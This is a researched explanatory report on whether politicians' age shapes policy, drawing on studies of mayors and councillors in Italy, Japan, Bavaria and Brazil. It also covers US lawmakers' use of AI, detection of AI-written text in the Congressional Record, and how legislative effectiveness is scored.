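Younger winners might govern differently because of their education or their shorter time in politics rather than their age. Alesina and colleagues therefore decided against a regression discontinuity. They compared each town with itself under mayors of different ages, and most of these comparisons also adjusted for the mayor's education, experience, sex and place of birth. This approach can adjust only for traits that the researchers measured. To make sure that a change in voters' preferences had not caused both the new mayor and the new policy, they repeated the analysis using only terms that followed a race decided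 by five points or less.

McClean kept the standard design, accepting that it cannot separate the effect of a mayor's age from the effects of other differences between younger and older mayors. The results also apply only to places with close races between a younger and an older candidate.

*Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy* (Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra, 2023) and *Young versus Old Politicians in Local Politics* (Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner, 2024) also use versions of this idea. The four teams did not all define "young" the same way.

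| Study | Officials | Data | Who counts as young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and colleagues | Italian mayors | about 23,000 mayoral terms, 1998–2014 | no cutoff; age in years, or the younger of the top two candidates |
| McClean | Japanese mayors | 6,371 elections, 2006–2019, of which the main analysis uses the close ones | under 50 |
| Baskaran and colleagues | Bavarian town councillors | 1,145 council elections in 355 municipalities, 1996–2020 | 40 or under |
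| Dahis and colleagues | mayors in the Brazilian Amazon | 169 close races, 2004–2016 | youngest fifth of candidates, about 35 or under |

### Italy: similar budgets, different timing

Italian mayors propose a budget for local services such as preschools, roads and waste collection, and the town council votes on it. Alesina and colleagues found that younger and older mayors raised and spent similar amounts over a whole term. None of their twelve estimates of the effect of age on average revenue, investment and day-to-day spending was statistically distinguishable from zero.

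Younger and older mayors differed in when they invested. In the year before an election, younger mayors who could run again increased investment by €7 to €8 per resident, roughly a tenth of the yearly average. Among those elected in close races, the increase was €9 to €10. Older mayors' investment hardly changed in either case. The figure for close races is more trustworthy because the statistical model passes a standard diagnostic test in that sample but fails it in the full sample.

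The pre-election increase shrank unevenly with age. It was smaller among mayors in their late thirties than among those aged 30 or under, changed little between ages 36 and 60, and was smaller again among those over 60. Alesina and colleagues warn against reading too much into this pattern because the estimates for each age group are imprecise.

Younger mayors were also more likely to be re-elected. Among mayors who were allowed to run again, 35 percent won another term, and each additional ten years of age reduced the chance by about seven percentage points. Roughly half of the gap arose because older mayors were less likely to run. Voters might also have rewarded younger mayors for governing better, but Alesina and colleagues found no sign of this. House prices, which they expected good local government to raise, did not depend on the mayor's age, and towns with younger mayors were no faster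 at turning budgeted spending into services.

### Japan and Bavaria: more money for child care

Japanese mayors have more control over their budgets. They alone can draft the annual budget, nearly all of them run as independents, and they face no term limits. McClean looked at the welfare spending they can set freely and compared the year before each election with the year after.

Municipalities that narrowly elected a mayor under 50 increased child welfare spending by about 36 percent relative to those that narrowly elected an older one. That comes to nearly 21,000 yen ($192) more per child under 15. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 74 percent. These percentages are approximate because McClean measured spending in logarithms, and an exact conversion would give 43 percent instead of 36. The result held for every age cutoff between 42 and 52. Spending on the elderly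 did not fall.

Other checks support the finding that the mayors themselves caused the change. Mayors under 50 had no effect on mandatory spending, which the central government largely determines. They raised money for child care by issuing municipal bonds and moving funds from other parts of the budget.

McClean also partly separated age from experience. Younger mayors are usually new to the job, so the increase might have come from new mayors of any age who wanted to make a mark. He therefore looked at races between a sitting mayor and a challenger. Challengers under 50 who narrowly won increased child welfare spending, but those 50 or over did not.

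The size of the effect is less certain. When McClean analysed all 6,371 elections with a method similar to the Italian one, mayors under 50 spent only about 7 percent more on child welfare. He regards that estimate as corroboration rather than a causal effect. Still, it suggests that younger mayors make less difference in ordinary municipalities than in closely contested ones.

Bavaria provides a test of whether young politicians matter when they cannot decide alone. Most of its councils have no more than a few dozen members, and a typical town's council has 16. Voters can give several votes to individual candidates on party lists. Each party wins seats roughly in proportion to its votes, and the candidates on its list with the most personal votes fill them. A few votes between candidates of the same party often decide who gets its last seats.

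Baskaran and colleagues treated these contests as lotteries. Suppose two young and two older candidates on one list are almost tied for its last two seats. If chance decides, one young candidate will get in on average. If both do, the council has one more young member than expected. They added up these differences across all the lists in a town and divided the total by the number of seats. They used the result to estimate how spending changes when the share of young councillors rises by chance.

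Raising the share of councillors aged 40 or under by ten percentage points, or between one and two people on a 16-member council, increased social spending's share of the budget by 0.7 percentage points. The average share was 8.5 percent. Nearly all of the increase went to child care. It probably did not come from electing more women, since lucky wins by young candidates were not related to the number of women on the council. Baskaran and colleagues still describe the result as the combined effect of age and the traits that come with it.

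The more detailed results are less stable across versions of the study. In an earlier version covering elections up to 2014, Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner's *Young vs. Old Politicians and Public Spending Priorities*, councils with more young members also spent more on schools, and they hired more child care staff but did not add places. In the 2024 version, the extra spending on schools is no longer significant. Young members bring about 1.5 more child care places per 1,000 residents, which is only weakly significant, but no clear increase in staff. Both versions support the finding on child care spending. The journal article, Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner's *Young versus old politicians and public spending priorities* (2024), also has higher social spending as its main result.

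### Brazil: less deforestation

Dahis and colleagues studied forest protection in Brazil, a policy with immediate drawbacks and benefits that come much later. Brazil measures forest loss by satellite, so local officials cannot falsify the figures. Mayors do not enforce environmental law directly, but they can influence clearing through farm programmes and roads, or by ignoring violations.

The researchers compared towns where a candidate from the youngest fifth narrowly won with towns where such a candidate narrowly lost. Towns with a young mayor lost 0.56 percentage points less of their forest each year, a 74 percent reduction from the comparison towns' average loss of 0.76 percent. Greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output also fell, and total output did not change significantly.

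An effect this large deserves some suspicion, since it rests on only 79 narrow wins and 90 narrow defeats. Given the standard error, the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 percent of the average to more than 100 percent, though a reduction above 100 percent is impossible. When the researchers gave all races within the chosen margin equal weight instead of favouring the closest ones, the reduction fell to about 50 percent and was no longer statistically significant. In races between a young candidate and one over about 55, the estimate was also not significant after they adjusted for the mayor's sex, education and other traits.

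Dahis and colleagues found no connection between a young mayor's victory and deforestation four years earlier, which the mayor could not have influenced. That makes it less likely that young candidates won in places that already had less clearing.

### Ambition, patience or generation

Researchers disagree about why younger politicians behave differently. Alesina and colleagues think the reason is ambition. A 40-year-old mayor can hope for decades in politics, perhaps in higher office, and so has more to lose from an election defeat than a 65-year-old. VoxEU's *Does a politician's age matter for policy?*, a column on the Italian results, explains why other explanations fit less well. Younger mayors invested more only when an election was near. If they were simply more energetic, they should obtain more money from higher levels of government every year, and if they cared more about the distant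 future, they should invest more every year.

The age gap was also smaller in towns that had to balance their budgets, a rule that leaves mayors less room to spend for votes. But nobody has shown that the extra spending won votes. Alesina and colleagues found a positive but statistically insignificant relationship between pre-election investment and re-election after close races.

Ambition is a less natural explanation for the Japanese results. If mayors under 50 had been seeking young people's votes, they should have increased child care spending most where young voters were numerous. But the estimated increase was larger where the electorate was older (56 percent, against 21 percent where it was younger), although the difference was not statistically significant. Younger mayors also roughly doubled long-term investment in child care while cutting short-term subsidies by about 23 percent.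 McClean concludes that younger mayors give more weight to what happens decades from now.

This does not entirely rule out ambition as an explanation, because opening a new nursery can also bring a mayor publicity. But McClean measured spending soon after the election, when a mayor who only wanted votes would have had less reason to hurry.

He also found evidence of a more personal motive. Mayors under 50 who had children increased child welfare spending by about 55 percent, compared with 22 percent for those without children, a significant difference. One younger mayor told him about struggling to find day care for their own child. An older mayor did not understand "why young people are complaining", since benefits were already more generous than when that mayor's generation had raised children.

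In the first version of *Politicians' Age and Long-Term Policy* (2022), Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra concluded that time horizons were the main reason young mayors protect the forest. Part of their evidence was that young mayors also spent more on education and investment. By February 2023 they favoured a cohort explanation, that young mayors belong to a generation that learned more about climate change at school.

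The researchers reached that conclusion by testing whether a ten-year age gap matters about as much at any age, as it should if a longer horizon were the reason. A 50-year-old who beats a 60-year-old should then reduce deforestation about as much as a 30-year-old who beats a 40-year-old. They took all close races, whatever the candidates' ages, and compared towns where the younger candidate won with towns where the older one won. Although electing someone from the youngest fifth reduced deforestation, electing the younger of two candidates made no statistically significant difference. The estimate was 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.10, from 3,766 yearly observations.

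Among races with a young candidate, the reduction in deforestation was, if anything, smaller when the rival was more than 20 years older. If young politicians reduce deforestation because they have longer time horizons, a wider age gap should have made the reduction larger.

Their other argument is that the effect of young mayors did not depend on traits such as education or party, which is what one would expect if a whole generation shared the same outlook. But among mayors over about 55, those who had been to college oversaw less deforestation. The researchers suggest that schools now teach everyone what only college graduates once learned. A policy brief from Universidad del Rosario (2023), where two of the three researchers worked, gives the same explanation. The effect did differ significantly by sex, however. For young women, the estimated reduction was 1.62 points, about twice the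 average rate of deforestation. A reduction that large is impossible, and the estimate probably reflects how few young women were in the sample.

The test with the younger candidate rules out an age effect that grows steadily with each year, but not one that stops at 35. People might care more about the environment while they are starting families, or owe fewer favours to local landowners early in their careers. Either temporary effect would produce the same result as a cohort effect. The researchers also did not measure what any mayor had learned at school. Even the February 2023 paper is inconsistent, since it favours a cohort effect in its abstract but still credits a longer time horizon in its conclusion.

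A better test would compare mayors who won at the same age in different election years. The Brazilian data cover four elections and 169 close races involving a young candidate, which is probably too few for that comparison.

A later 2023 version adds that young mayors hire more young officials, and Dahis and colleagues still prefer the cohort explanation. In Italy, older mayors who won close elections also formed older executive committees, according to *Does a politician's age affect their policies?* (2015), a World Economic Forum column by the Italian team. A mayor's age may therefore affect policy partly through the people the mayor brings in, who could differ from their predecessors in training and experience as well as age.

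### Studies that found no effect

The strongest published null result is for average budgets in Italy, because it comes from the largest of the four samples and is precise enough to rule out large effects. In the full sample, each additional year of a mayor's age changed average investment by less than €0.10 per resident, with a standard error of €0.13. A ten-year age gap is therefore unlikely to change investment by more than about €4 per resident, on an average of €78.

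This finding does not contradict the Japanese and Bavarian results, because Alesina and colleagues examined broad totals, which would not change if a mayor moved money from road repairs to nurseries. In Bavaria, the earlier version of the study found that young councillors paid for child care by trimming other items, without increasing total spending, taxes or debt.

Rinderle's (2023) master's thesis covers more than 32,000 Brazilian municipal governments from 2002 to 2022. Using a regression discontinuity and other models, she found that the age of mayors and councillors had no coherent effect on how towns divided their budgets, apart from a few patterns in particular areas. Dahis and colleagues had found that young mayors in the Amazon spent three percentage points more of their budgets on education, but that estimate rests on only 267 yearly observations. The thesis has not been through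 journal review, so it deserves less weight than a published article, but its much broader sample is a reason to doubt that young mayors change budgets throughout Brazil.

Brender and Drazen, in *Do Leaders Affect Government Spending Priorities?*, examined 71 democracies from 1972 to 2003 and found that replacing a leader had no significant short-run effect on the mix of central government spending. They did not study age, but if new leaders rarely change the mix quickly, younger ones probably would not either.

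### What carries over to technology

Baskaran and colleagues review earlier research on politicians' age and policy, covering budget cycles, bills for the elderly, deforestation and welfare spending. They name no study of digital government, broadband or smart-city projects. Any conclusion about technology therefore depends on how similar technology policy is to the subjects researchers have studied.

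A Japanese mayor can put more money for nurseries into next year's budget, whereas a member of Congress cannot single-handedly impose rules on AI companies. The Bavarian councils are the closest parallel to Congress, because their members also have to persuade colleagues. In the 2024 version of their paper, Baskaran and colleagues found that young councillors had most influence in small councils, in councils with few parties, and when they belonged to the largest party. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a few young members in a chamber of 435 would achieve much less. The pattern is tentative, though, because the earlier version found no significant difference by council size.

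Child care is also an unusual subject because people in their thirties and forties often have small children and people in their sixties usually do not. Baskaran and colleagues cite Fiva and colleagues (2023), who found that younger members of the Norwegian parliament spoke more about child care and schools, while older members of the same party spoke more about health care. There is no comparable position on AI regulation that goes with being young.

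Protecting a forest is a better comparison, because some AI rules would also impose costs now to prevent harm later. If time horizons explain the Brazilian results, younger lawmakers may be more willing to accept those costs. If the results instead reflect what a generation learned at school, they are less relevant to AI. Almost every current lawmaker finished school before ChatGPT existed, so even the youngest had to learn about generative AI as adults.

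Ambition could make younger lawmakers quicker to take up a new technology without making them better at governing it. Young Italian mayors concentrated their extra spending in the year when voters were most likely to notice it. By analogy, an ambitious young legislator might introduce an AI bill shortly before an election and lose interest afterwards. The closest Italian measure of responsiveness is how quickly towns delivered services, and the mayor's age made no difference to that speed.

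Most proposals to make Congress younger would also produce a smaller change in age than these studies examined. The young officials were about 35 or under in Brazil, 40 or under in Bavaria and under 50 in Japan. Replacing a 75-year-old senator with a 60-year-old is more like the Brazilian comparison of any younger candidate with any older one, which found no effect. Deforestation was also not significantly higher in towns that narrowly elected a mayor over about 55 than in towns that narrowly rejected one.

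Researchers could use the same design to study technology policy directly. They could record how soon towns put permits online or applied for broadband money after a close race. In state legislatures, they could count the AI bills introduced by the winners of seats that a younger candidate narrowly won or lost. This would avoid the problem of one young member being outvoted, but it would still measure the combined effect of a politician's age and other traits, including education and experience.

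## Do lawmakers who do not use AI regulate it worse?

Older lawmakers may be slower to understand a technology because they have never used it. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, reported for the news site Axios that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors do not use AI or have rarely done so. The table lists the politicians whose ages and answers about their AI use Axios published in September, from youngest to oldest, with regular users in bold.

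| Politician | Age | Post | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Beshear | 48 | Governor of Kentucky | Only the AI summaries in Google searches |
| Tim Kaine | 68 | Senator, Virginia | "Not intentionally" |
| Sheldon Whitehouse | 70 | Senator, Rhode Island | Only what appears when he searches Google |
| Susan Collins | 73 | Senator, Maine | Does not seek it out |
| Frank Pallone | 74 | Senior Democrat, House Energy and Commerce Committee | Does not think he has ever used it |
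| **John Hickenlooper** | 74 | Senator, Colorado | Uses it "for everything" |
| Roger Wicker | 75 | Chair, Senate Armed Services Committee | "Heavens no" |
| **Don Beyer** | 76 | Representative, Virginia | Studied machine learning for a master's degree; prefers the chatbot Claude |
| Mazie Hirono | 78 | Senator, Hawaii | No, but may start |
| **Bobby Scott** | 79 | Senior Democrat, House Education and Workforce Committee | Every day |
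| Rosa DeLauro | 83 | Senior Democrat, House Appropriations Committee | Not personally |
| James Risch | 83 | Chair, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Not personally |
| Maxine Waters | 88 | Representative, California | Cannot remember |

House Speaker Mike Johnson is only 54, but in late 2025 he told an interviewer that he didn't think he had ever used AI.

*Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026), published five months before the Axios article, gave almost the opposite impression. More than a dozen Democratic senators said they were experimenting with chatbots. Angus King, 82, consulted Claude on his phone during a hearing to get figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. Mark Kelly, 62, had tried to build his own applications with Claude. Jeff Merkley, 69, and Dick Durbin, 81, were wary.

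### Why interviews give no rate and no age pattern

Axios counted non-users, but calculating their share also requires knowing how many politicians its reporters asked. Twenty-five non-users would be five in six if the reporters asked 30 politicians, but one in ten if they asked 250. Two dozen people are only about 4 percent of the 535 voting members of Congress and 50 governors combined, and the true share of non-users could be anywhere above that.

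The ages are no more informative. The three regular users in the table average 76 years and the other ten average 74, but this doesn't show that older politicians use AI more. The reporters named Hickenlooper, Beyer and Scott as exceptions to their story. They also sought out leaders of important committees, who tend to be old. Even if four in ten politicians of every age avoided AI, interviewing committee chairs would produce a list of non-users in their seventies.

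People also mean different things by "using AI". Beshear, Whitehouse and Collins all see AI-generated text on their screens and still describe themselves as non-users or close to it. Hirono answered "No" to Axios, but in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* she said that she does not use chatbots frequently. Politicians may have a reason to play down their use. A Republican senator who spoke to Axios anonymously mentioned polls in which voters are increasingly turning against AI.

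Workplace rules complicate the comparison further. The Senate approved three chatbots and offered each employee a free licence for one of two of them, according to a notice obtained by FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. But McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reports that Senate offices are not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. That restriction applies to senators of any age.

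### AI-written text in the Congressional Record

Analyzing text avoids relying on what people remember or admit about using AI. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran everything in the Congressional Record (the official account of proceedings) and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. In the most recent three months, Pangram classed 25 percent of the documents in the Record as AI-generated.

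Few of these were speeches that members gave in the chamber. About 3 percent of floor speeches were largely AI-written, compared with 26 percent of "extensions of remarks", the congratulations, tributes and commentary that members submit in writing. Including speeches written with some AI help roughly doubled the 3 percent figure.

House members used more AI than senators. Decker attributes part of the gap to differences in age and part to differences in the number of written remarks they submit, but some of it remained after he accounted for both. He also found that newer members use more AI, which may reflect their age as well as their short tenure.

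Decker suspected that staff explained much of the pattern, and he first reported that aides who change offices take their AI habits with them. He later withdrew this result because his method had not accounted for the general rise in AI use. When AI use is rising everywhere, an office that hires a new aide will usually produce more AI text afterwards, whoever the aide is. His corrected analysis showed no evidence that aides carry the habit with them, although the introduction to his article still states the original finding.

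A detector also measures AI use by a lawmaker's office rather than by the lawmaker. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes the office of Representative Cleo Fields, who does not use AI. His press secretary, Sydney Broome, is 22 and uses Claude to look up reporters' contact details, which saves her three or four hours a week. She won't use it to write anything in Fields's name, so a detector would miss her use of it. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment, including the words "Claude responded". Luna said she herself prefers a rival chatbot, Grok.

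The software may also make mistakes. Decker describes Pangram as exceptionally accurate, with a particular emphasis on avoiding false alarms, but one reader commented that no detector can avoid them entirely. The false alarm rate matters most for floor speeches. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human-written speech in a hundred, false alarms would make up about a third of the 3 percent of speeches it flagged.

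Decker also tested whether AI use changed what offices produced. He had Claude rate each text on five scales, including economic and social ideology, and found no real difference in the substantive bills. Offices that used AI also did not introduce more bills, after he accounted for their earlier productivity. These comparisons come closest to testing whether AI users legislate differently, but they cover only the politics and number of bills. A commenter from the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI adoption in legislatures, pointed out that bill counts miss oversight and the quality of legislation.

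More use of AI could even make laws worse. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the strain AI-written drafts put on the lawyers who turn members' ideas into statutes. The post argues that a draft law is almost bound to be poor when a chatbot is the only step between the idea and the draft, but that drafters who go back and forth with the tool may do better.

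### What state and local officials say

An anonymous poll of the Ohio legislature on 2 March 2026 is closer to a proper survey, though a small one. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 40 members responded, and most said they use AI in their legislative work. Only 3 percent thought people should avoid it.

Using AI had not settled their views on policy. Thirty-eight percent were undecided about whether state government should use more of it, and 39 percent about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Among Democrats, 73 percent wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans, who were more likely to prefer state rules. The percentages are consistent with responses from 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case one Democrat changing sides would move the Democratic figure by almost seven points. The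 published results do not break members down by age, and doing so would leave only a few in each group.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, had a much larger sample. They surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023. Fifty-two percent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30 percent felt adequately informed. (The results section puts the first figure at 54 percent.)

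The researchers did not include this question in the models that tested for age, so it is unknown whether older officials felt less prepared. Officials who feel informed are also not necessarily well informed. An official who admits to knowing little about AI may judge it better than a confident colleague who knows no more.

In surveys of officials in 2022 and 2023, age had no statistically significant effect on support for government regulation of AI or for any of 15 specific policies. Party and survey year mattered far more. Support for regulation rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, which looks like a period effect.

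Age was significant on one question about AI's impact. Officials' expectation that AI would increase surveillance was 0.010 points lower on a five-point scale for each additional year of age. Hatz and colleagues call this very close to zero, but it adds up to 0.3 points between officials aged 40 and 70, which is modest but not trivial. For comparison, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether government should regulate AI was about 0.7 points.

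The sample also made age differences hard to detect, because few local officials are young. Of the 848 who gave a year of birth, only 57 were born after 1980.

### The argument for hands-on experience

The critics Otterbein and colleagues interviewed believe that politicians cannot grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it. Rob Flaherty, a 35-year-old Democratic strategist, argued that politicians need to understand what the technology can do to decide what to do about it. Senator Jim Banks, 47, said that experience with it helps when writing laws. Bernie Sanders, one of the loudest critics of unregulated AI, agrees. At 84 he recorded a conversation with Claude about privacy and data centres, and told Bobic and Larreal that people can't understand the subject without getting "a sense of what the technology is about".

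Regular use does teach things that are hard to learn from a briefing. A chatbot can give a false figure as fluently as a true one, and people who use it for work soon learn where to check. King trusts Claude with data but is careful with its analysis. People who give a chatbot the same task every few months also see how quickly the answers improve.

Brief or narrow experience with AI can be worse than none. Merkley recalled exchanging about three sentences with a voice assistant, possibly Alexa, when such devices were new, and said it "freaked me out". The only AI that Kaine knows well is a tool that summarises his e-mails and often gets them wrong. Anyone who judged all AI by that tool would badly underestimate what AI can do. The Washington Post reports that the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which refuses to write criticism of politicians or parties. A member who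 used nothing else might conclude that chatbots cannot produce political attacks.

Kaine replied that he has read a great deal about AI and trusts his own judgment more than the software's. Pallone said through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated, and that members don't need to chat with AI all day to know they must rein it in.

Pallone is right that lawmakers do not need to use something to decide whether to regulate it. Congress can learn what heroin does from doctors, overdose figures and police records, and a member would learn little useful for policy by trying it. But the comparison with heroin is less helpful on how to regulate AI. The law mostly forbids heroin, while AI has many uses that nearly everyone wants to keep, so lawmakers must decide which to allow and on what terms. Heroin, unlike AI, also does not change from year to year, so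 old knowledge of it is still useful.

### Which decisions need a user's knowledge

Most of the AI questions now before Congress concern harm and law. The CHATBOT Act, led by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes it as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Many state laws on children's online safety have not survived such challenges. Using a chatbot to plan holidays will not teach a senator how months of conversation affect a lonely 13-year-old, or how a court will rule. Clinical studies, families' testimony and constitutional lawyers are better guides on these questions.

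Hands-on knowledge helps with the details of a bill. The GUARD Act, another children's bill, would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. Someone who has set up a few accounts will quickly think of ways round that, such as borrowing a parent's login, and will ask the sponsors about them.

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a House roundtable in April where members' worries divided in the same way. William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use a person's likeness in pornographic images. The answer depends on the harm to victims and on criminal law, and doesn't require experience with chatbots. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal employees may be giving sensitive data to chatbots. Knowing how people behave with these tools at work helps with that problem. Most of the congressional staff who spoke to The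 Washington Post said they did not know Congress's rules on using AI.

Everyday use of AI helps lawmakers least with the most powerful systems. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* cites the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. To know whether such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, lawmakers need the results of controlled tests by specialists. Using a public chatbot every day would not show them this, and it could falsely reassure them because the chatbot may be weaker than the model they are regulating.

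A lawmaker's personal experience with AI probably matters most in questioning witnesses, when the member has to recognise an evasive answer without time to consult staff. In other work, an adviser who knows the technology can make up for the member's inexperience.

Heavy use of AI also has a drawback, because lawmakers come to depend on products made by the companies they regulate. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, told The Washington Post that he wants to be sure "we're using AI, and AI isn't using us".

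### Neglect or stricter views?

Several of the non-users who spoke to Axios are interested in legislating on AI, which suggests that they are not neglecting it. Pallone wants to rein in a "dangerous technology", and Beshear supports robust regulation. DeLauro said she needs a "primer on AI" and that it is now much more important to be engaged. Hirono told NOTUS that she is interested in regulating AI because she knows what it is capable of.

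Nearly all of these politicians are Democrats, who tend to favour stricter rules anyway. Some politicians who use AI are just as strict. Chris Murphy, 52, uses Claude to find the right phrase and wants tight rules to protect children. The anonymous Republican senator blamed a "knee-jerk" hostility to AI among some colleagues partly on how few of them use it, but their hostility could equally be why they don't use it. To find out whether non-use itself goes with stricter views, researchers would have to compare users and non-users within the same party.

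Older members of the public have taken the risks of AI more seriously than younger ones. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Each person rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13 that included data privacy, AI-assisted cyberattacks and bias in hiring. Eighty-five percent of people over 73 rated the issues "very important", compared with 40 percent of those under 38. Older people were also less supportive of developing AI.

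The 2018 result comes from a single point in time, so it cannot separate the effect of age from that of generation. It also dates from more than four years before most people had used a chatbot, so opinion may have changed since. The survey of local officials found no such age gap in support for regulation, perhaps because it included so few young people. Still, the 2018 result fits poorly with the idea that older people ignore AI because they do not understand it.

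Zhang and Dafoe found a similar gap between people with and without technical training. Those with degrees in computer science or engineering rated each of the 13 problems less important than other people did. They may have known that some fears were exaggerated, or been fond of their own field. If using AI has the same effect on lawmakers, a Congress of enthusiasts would be better informed about what the technology can do and less inclined to restrain it.

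## Does long service help or slow technology lawmaking?

Lawmakers who understand AI still have to get a bill through committee and both chambers and win the president's signature, and most learn how to do that only by serving for years. A younger member can have more of this experience than an older one. A 50-year-old in the tenth year of House service has had time to learn the rules, find allies in the other party and take over a subcommittee, while a 70-year-old in a first term may still be hiring staff.

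If experience makes lawmakers good at governing technology, a long-serving 50-year-old should do better than a newly elected 70-year-old. If long service makes members stale, the 70-year-old may be more likely to take up AI. A comparison by age alone would wrongly treat the 70-year-old as the more experienced member.

### How a committee chair can stop a bill

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes an AI bill can block it without a vote by never scheduling it, and the bill dies when the two-year Congress ends. The reason for not scheduling a bill may have little to do with technology. The committee may be busy with a spending deadline, the chair may prefer a colleague's version, or party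 leaders may not want a floor vote that divides their members.

Members of Congress can bypass a committee chair who holds up a bill. A majority of House members can sign a petition that forces the bill out of committee, though they seldom do. A Senate rule lets senators put a bill directly on the chamber's calendar, but the bill can stay there until the Congress ends if the leaders never call it up.

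Committee chairs have usually served for a long time. According to Leadership Now Project's *Congress needs a Succession Plan*, Republicans have limited their committee leaders to three terms, or six years, since 1995, while Democrats have no such limit. A Democratic chair can therefore decide what happens to bills on a subject for much longer. The group, which campaigns for younger leadership, thinks the difference in term limits largely explains why about 20 percent of Democratic lawmakers are 75 or older, against about 7 percent of Republicans. The explanation is plausible, but the group does not test it.

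Party also affects whether lawmakers' expertise gets used. Democracy's *Revitalizing Political Leadership* argues that when a majority shuts the minority out of lawmaking, the legislature loses the minority's expertise. In the current House, that could include the expertise of Don Beyer, a minority-party member with training in machine learning.

### How political scientists score effectiveness

Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, who direct the Center for Effective Lawmaking, give every member of Congress a Legislative Effectiveness Score for each two-year Congress since 1973. The score depends on how many bills a member sponsors, how far they get and how important they are. As the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology* explains, it uses the member's share of all the bills in the chamber that reach each of five stages:

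score = (N ÷ 5) × (share of bills introduced + share with action in committee + share with action beyond committee + share passing the chamber + share becoming law)

N is the number of members, and multiplying by N ÷ 5 makes the average score 1. Within each share, a bill that only does something like name a post office counts once, an ordinary substantive bill five times, and a bill that attracted notable attention from specialist reporters ten times.

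Suppose a chamber of 100 members introduces 1,000 ordinary bills. Committees act on 200 of them, 100 get further action, 50 pass and 10 become law. A member who introduces ten bills that all die without committee action has 1 percent of the introductions and scores 0.2. If one of the ten becomes law, the member also has 0.5 percent of the bills that committees acted on, 1 percent of those that got further action, 2 percent of those that passed and 10 percent of those that became law, and the score rises to 2.9. A member who introduces 50 bills that all die without committee action scores 1.0, which is the average.

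Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, used these scores to estimate which factors were associated with success in each chamber from 1973 to 2015. They had one observation for each member in each Congress, for a total of 8,966 in the House and 2,086 in the Senate. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures for seniority, which they measured in two-year Congresses.

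| Change in a member's situation | House score | Senate score |
|---|---|---|
| Chairing a committee | +3.12 | +1.09 |
| Chairing a subcommittee | +0.76 | +0.18 |
| Belonging to the majority party | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| Being a newcomer | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Being in a fifth Congress instead of a first | +0.22 | +0.25 |

In the House, the 50-year-old in the example would score about 0.3 points higher than the 70-year-old newcomer, combining the effect of seniority with the small disadvantage of being new. Chairing a subcommittee would add more than twice as much, and chairing a full committee about ten times as much. Years of service matter mostly because they lead to chair positions. The model does not include age, so it predicts the same score for a newcomer of 30 as for one of 70.

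Senators' scores rise with each additional Congress they serve, but by less each time. The estimates imply that scores peak after about eleven Congresses, or 22 years, and then decline. The decline could be an effect of age, since senators with that much service are rarely young, or veterans may be spending more time on work that the score leaves out. There is no sign of a decline in the House.

In *Legislative Effectiveness and Legislative Careers*, Padró i Miquel and Snyder (2006) followed the same legislators from term to term to test whether veterans score higher on effectiveness only because weaker legislators lose or quit. Effectiveness rose sharply over the first few terms, even after the researchers accounted for the posts members held, and did not decline through nine terms. They concluded that legislators learn by doing and that the departure of weaker members explains only part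 of the rise. They also found that the most talented members moved into powerful positions faster, so chairs score higher partly because talented members are more likely to become chairs.

Experience gained outside a chamber helps less than service in it. Hansen and Treul (2024) found that a general background in government and politics gave legislators no consistent advantage in lawmaking, although state senators did better if they had first served in the lower house. In Volden and Wiseman's data, former House members were more effective senators than others only if they had been effective in the House.

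*Age and Congressional Leader Success* (Drinkwine, 2026), a small undergraduate study, found that older congressional leaders were less effective than younger ones between 1973 and 2025. It divided each leader's effectiveness score by a benchmark that accounts for seniority, majority status and committee chairs, so tenure is unlikely to explain the whole result. But party leaders spend much of their time deciding what happens to other members' bills, and the score doesn't count that work. Older leaders may score lower simply because they sponsor fewer bills of their own.

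Volden and Wiseman's Legislative Effectiveness Score counts only the progress of bills a lawmaker sponsors, so a committee chair who blocks other members' technology bills does not lose points for it. Senator Tom Coburn, whom Volden and Wiseman call a contrarian, scored poorly despite his great influence. A chair who blocked ten good AI bills and passed two bills naming post offices would still be rated as mildly productive.

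### Laws made from other people's bills

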